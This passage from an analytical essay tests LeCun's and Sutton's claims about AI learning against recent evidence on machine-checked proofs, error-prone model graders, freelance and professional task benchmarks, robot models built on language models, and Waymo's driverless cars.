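LeCun's remark makes more sense if it is about predicting the consequences of actions. In mathematics, as in the ARC games, the rules determine exactly what follows from each step, and a model can write the result in a finite set of symbols. A robot that pushes a cup can't predict the result as exactly. This difference explains why reinforcement learning works so well on proofs, and it would still apply if the proof were completely new.

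### Discovery and learning from experience

In June, before the autumn's proofs, Sutton said that AlphaProof and Claude Code are capable of true discovery because something evaluates what they produce. He and Silver had already used AlphaProof in 2025 as an example of learning from experience, since it learned mostly from proofs it had generated itself. By Sutton's standard for discovery, the new results qualify, and they support his claim that human examples alone are not enough.

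AlphaProof also kept learning while it worked on a task, which Sutton says language models fail to do, so it fits his ideas better than most products do. For the hardest Olympiad problems in 2024, it generated many variations of each problem, tried to prove them, and updated its weights on the results before returning to the original. This took up to three days for a single problem. The Claude model apparently got help from OpenAI's construction with less computation, by reading it.

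The results give less support to Sutton's view that human text is the wrong place to start, because AlphaProof and Claude both learned from human text before they learned from reward.

In ARC Prize's technical report on 2025, Chollet and his co-authors argued that leading models' reasoning about a subject still depended on how well their training covered it. Textbooks, papers and mathlib cover mathematics unusually well. Chollet could therefore accept both proofs without giving up his view, as long as the models had combined methods from their training. His view is hard to refute with any proof in an established field, because such a proof always uses established ideas. Researchers would learn more by inventing a small mathematical theory after a model's training had ended and measuring how many examples the model needed before it could prove theorems in that theory.

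Idrissi often uses language models to find counterexamples and try out proofs, but he has seen little evidence that they can build a theory over time or decide which results should organise a paper. This is his own experience, not a controlled test. Still, a proof checker doesn't test whether a definition is fruitful, so theory-building is one of the areas where training on checked answers would be expected to help least.

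### Work that no program can mark

The evidence on tasks without a checker is mixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

Developers can replace the checker with a second model that grades answers, but small grading errors do a lot of damage when a task is hard. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts at a difficult legal memo are good. The grader approves 95% of the good ones and mistakenly approves 5% of the bad ones:

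good attempts approved = 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

bad attempts approved = 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

Only about 16% of the approved attempts are good, so the training mostly reinforces bad memos that the grader approved by mistake. If half of all attempts were good, about 95% of those the same grader approved would be good. Lean almost never accepts an incorrect proof, so reinforcement learning can keep working even when correct proofs are very rare.

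Programming lies in between, because tests check what a program does on certain inputs but not whether other people can read and maintain it. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes it asked them to review, all of which had passed the tests in a popular benchmark. The result shows how far a test score can overstate the quality of the work, though the rejection rate may be lower now because the changes came from models released in 2024 and 2025.

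Language models do very well on some tasks that have no automatic checker. OpenAI's GDPval test uses assignments from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professional in 83% of comparisons. So skill carries over to work that only people can judge, at least when the assignment is clear and comes with the necessary documents.

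AI agents did much worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 real freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and video games, and people judged whether a client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Today's models would probably do much better, but even the models of that time did well on GDPval. Neither test has an automatic checker, so the lack of one can't explain the difference. The freelance projects were longer, and many depended on judging how something looks or moves, which fits LeCun's diagnosis better than Marcus's.

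Another difficulty in scientific research is that a computer can automatically check whether a calculation is correct, but not whether anyone should care about the answer. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist, let Claude look for problems that suited it and used the results to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found links to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) writes that many of the links were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered to them.

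### Robots built on language models

LeCun said in Seoul that nobody has a robot that can do a task without being trained for it. Much of the competition to his own approach comes from vision-language-action models. Developers make these by taking a language model that can also process images and training it on recordings of robots, so that it outputs movements as well as words.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, produces robot actions as tokens, in the same way as it produces sentences. Its developers divided each kind of movement, such as turning the gripper, into 256 steps and gave every step its own token. On objects, backgrounds and surroundings that weren't in the robot recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the same pretraining on text and images from the web. This is good evidence that such pretraining teaches a model something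 useful for acting in the physical world.

In April 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence had robots running its model π0.5 tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The model first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements to carry it out. Recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks made up only 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training. The rest included data from other robots and images with text from the web. When the team left out the web data, the robot got worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object.

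Later that year, the company trained a newer model, π*0.6, on its own attempts and people's corrections. It used a value function that estimated how far the robot was from finishing, much as Sutton recommends. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In January 2026, another company, Figure, showed a humanoid robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in about four minutes without help. We can't tell from this single demonstration how often the robot fails.

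These robots do longer and more delicate tasks than V-JEPA 2 has managed, so starting from a language model is less of a handicap in robotics than LeCun's argument suggests. But they also took far more robot data to train. Physical Intelligence trained π0, the first model in the series, on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, while V-JEPA 2's planner used less than 62 hours. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same tasks with the same data. LeCun is right that robots still usually need new training to learn a new household skill, although π0.5 didn't need training in each new house.

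### Driverless cars

LeCun's favourite example is driving. He is right that no car is "level 5", which means able to drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo, the leading company, runs a level 4 service, which works without a driver but only in areas the company has prepared.

Waymo's driverless cars perform very well within the areas they serve. The company said in February 2026 that it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It also reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places.

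The teenager in LeCun's comparison needs only a few hours of practice, but has already spent about sixteen years learning how people and objects move, and isn't very safe at first. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Waymo's cars have had far more practice and drive more safely where they operate. The comparison is good evidence that people learn more efficiently, but it doesn't show that a machine has to learn like a person to drive well.

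Waymo's record also provides little evidence about language models, because most of its system consists of networks that combine camera, radar and laser data. The company uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to help with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. In February 2026 it announced a world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates artificial camera and laser data for events its cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado. Waymo uses this data to train and test its cars in simulation, so LeCun's objection to generating every detail during planning doesn't apply.

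Self-driving cars can still fail in unusual conditions, as some of Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. With lights out across much of the city, the requests piled up, and cars stood still in the road until Waymo suspended its service. Most human drivers kept moving, although they had probably never seen so many dark traffic lights either.
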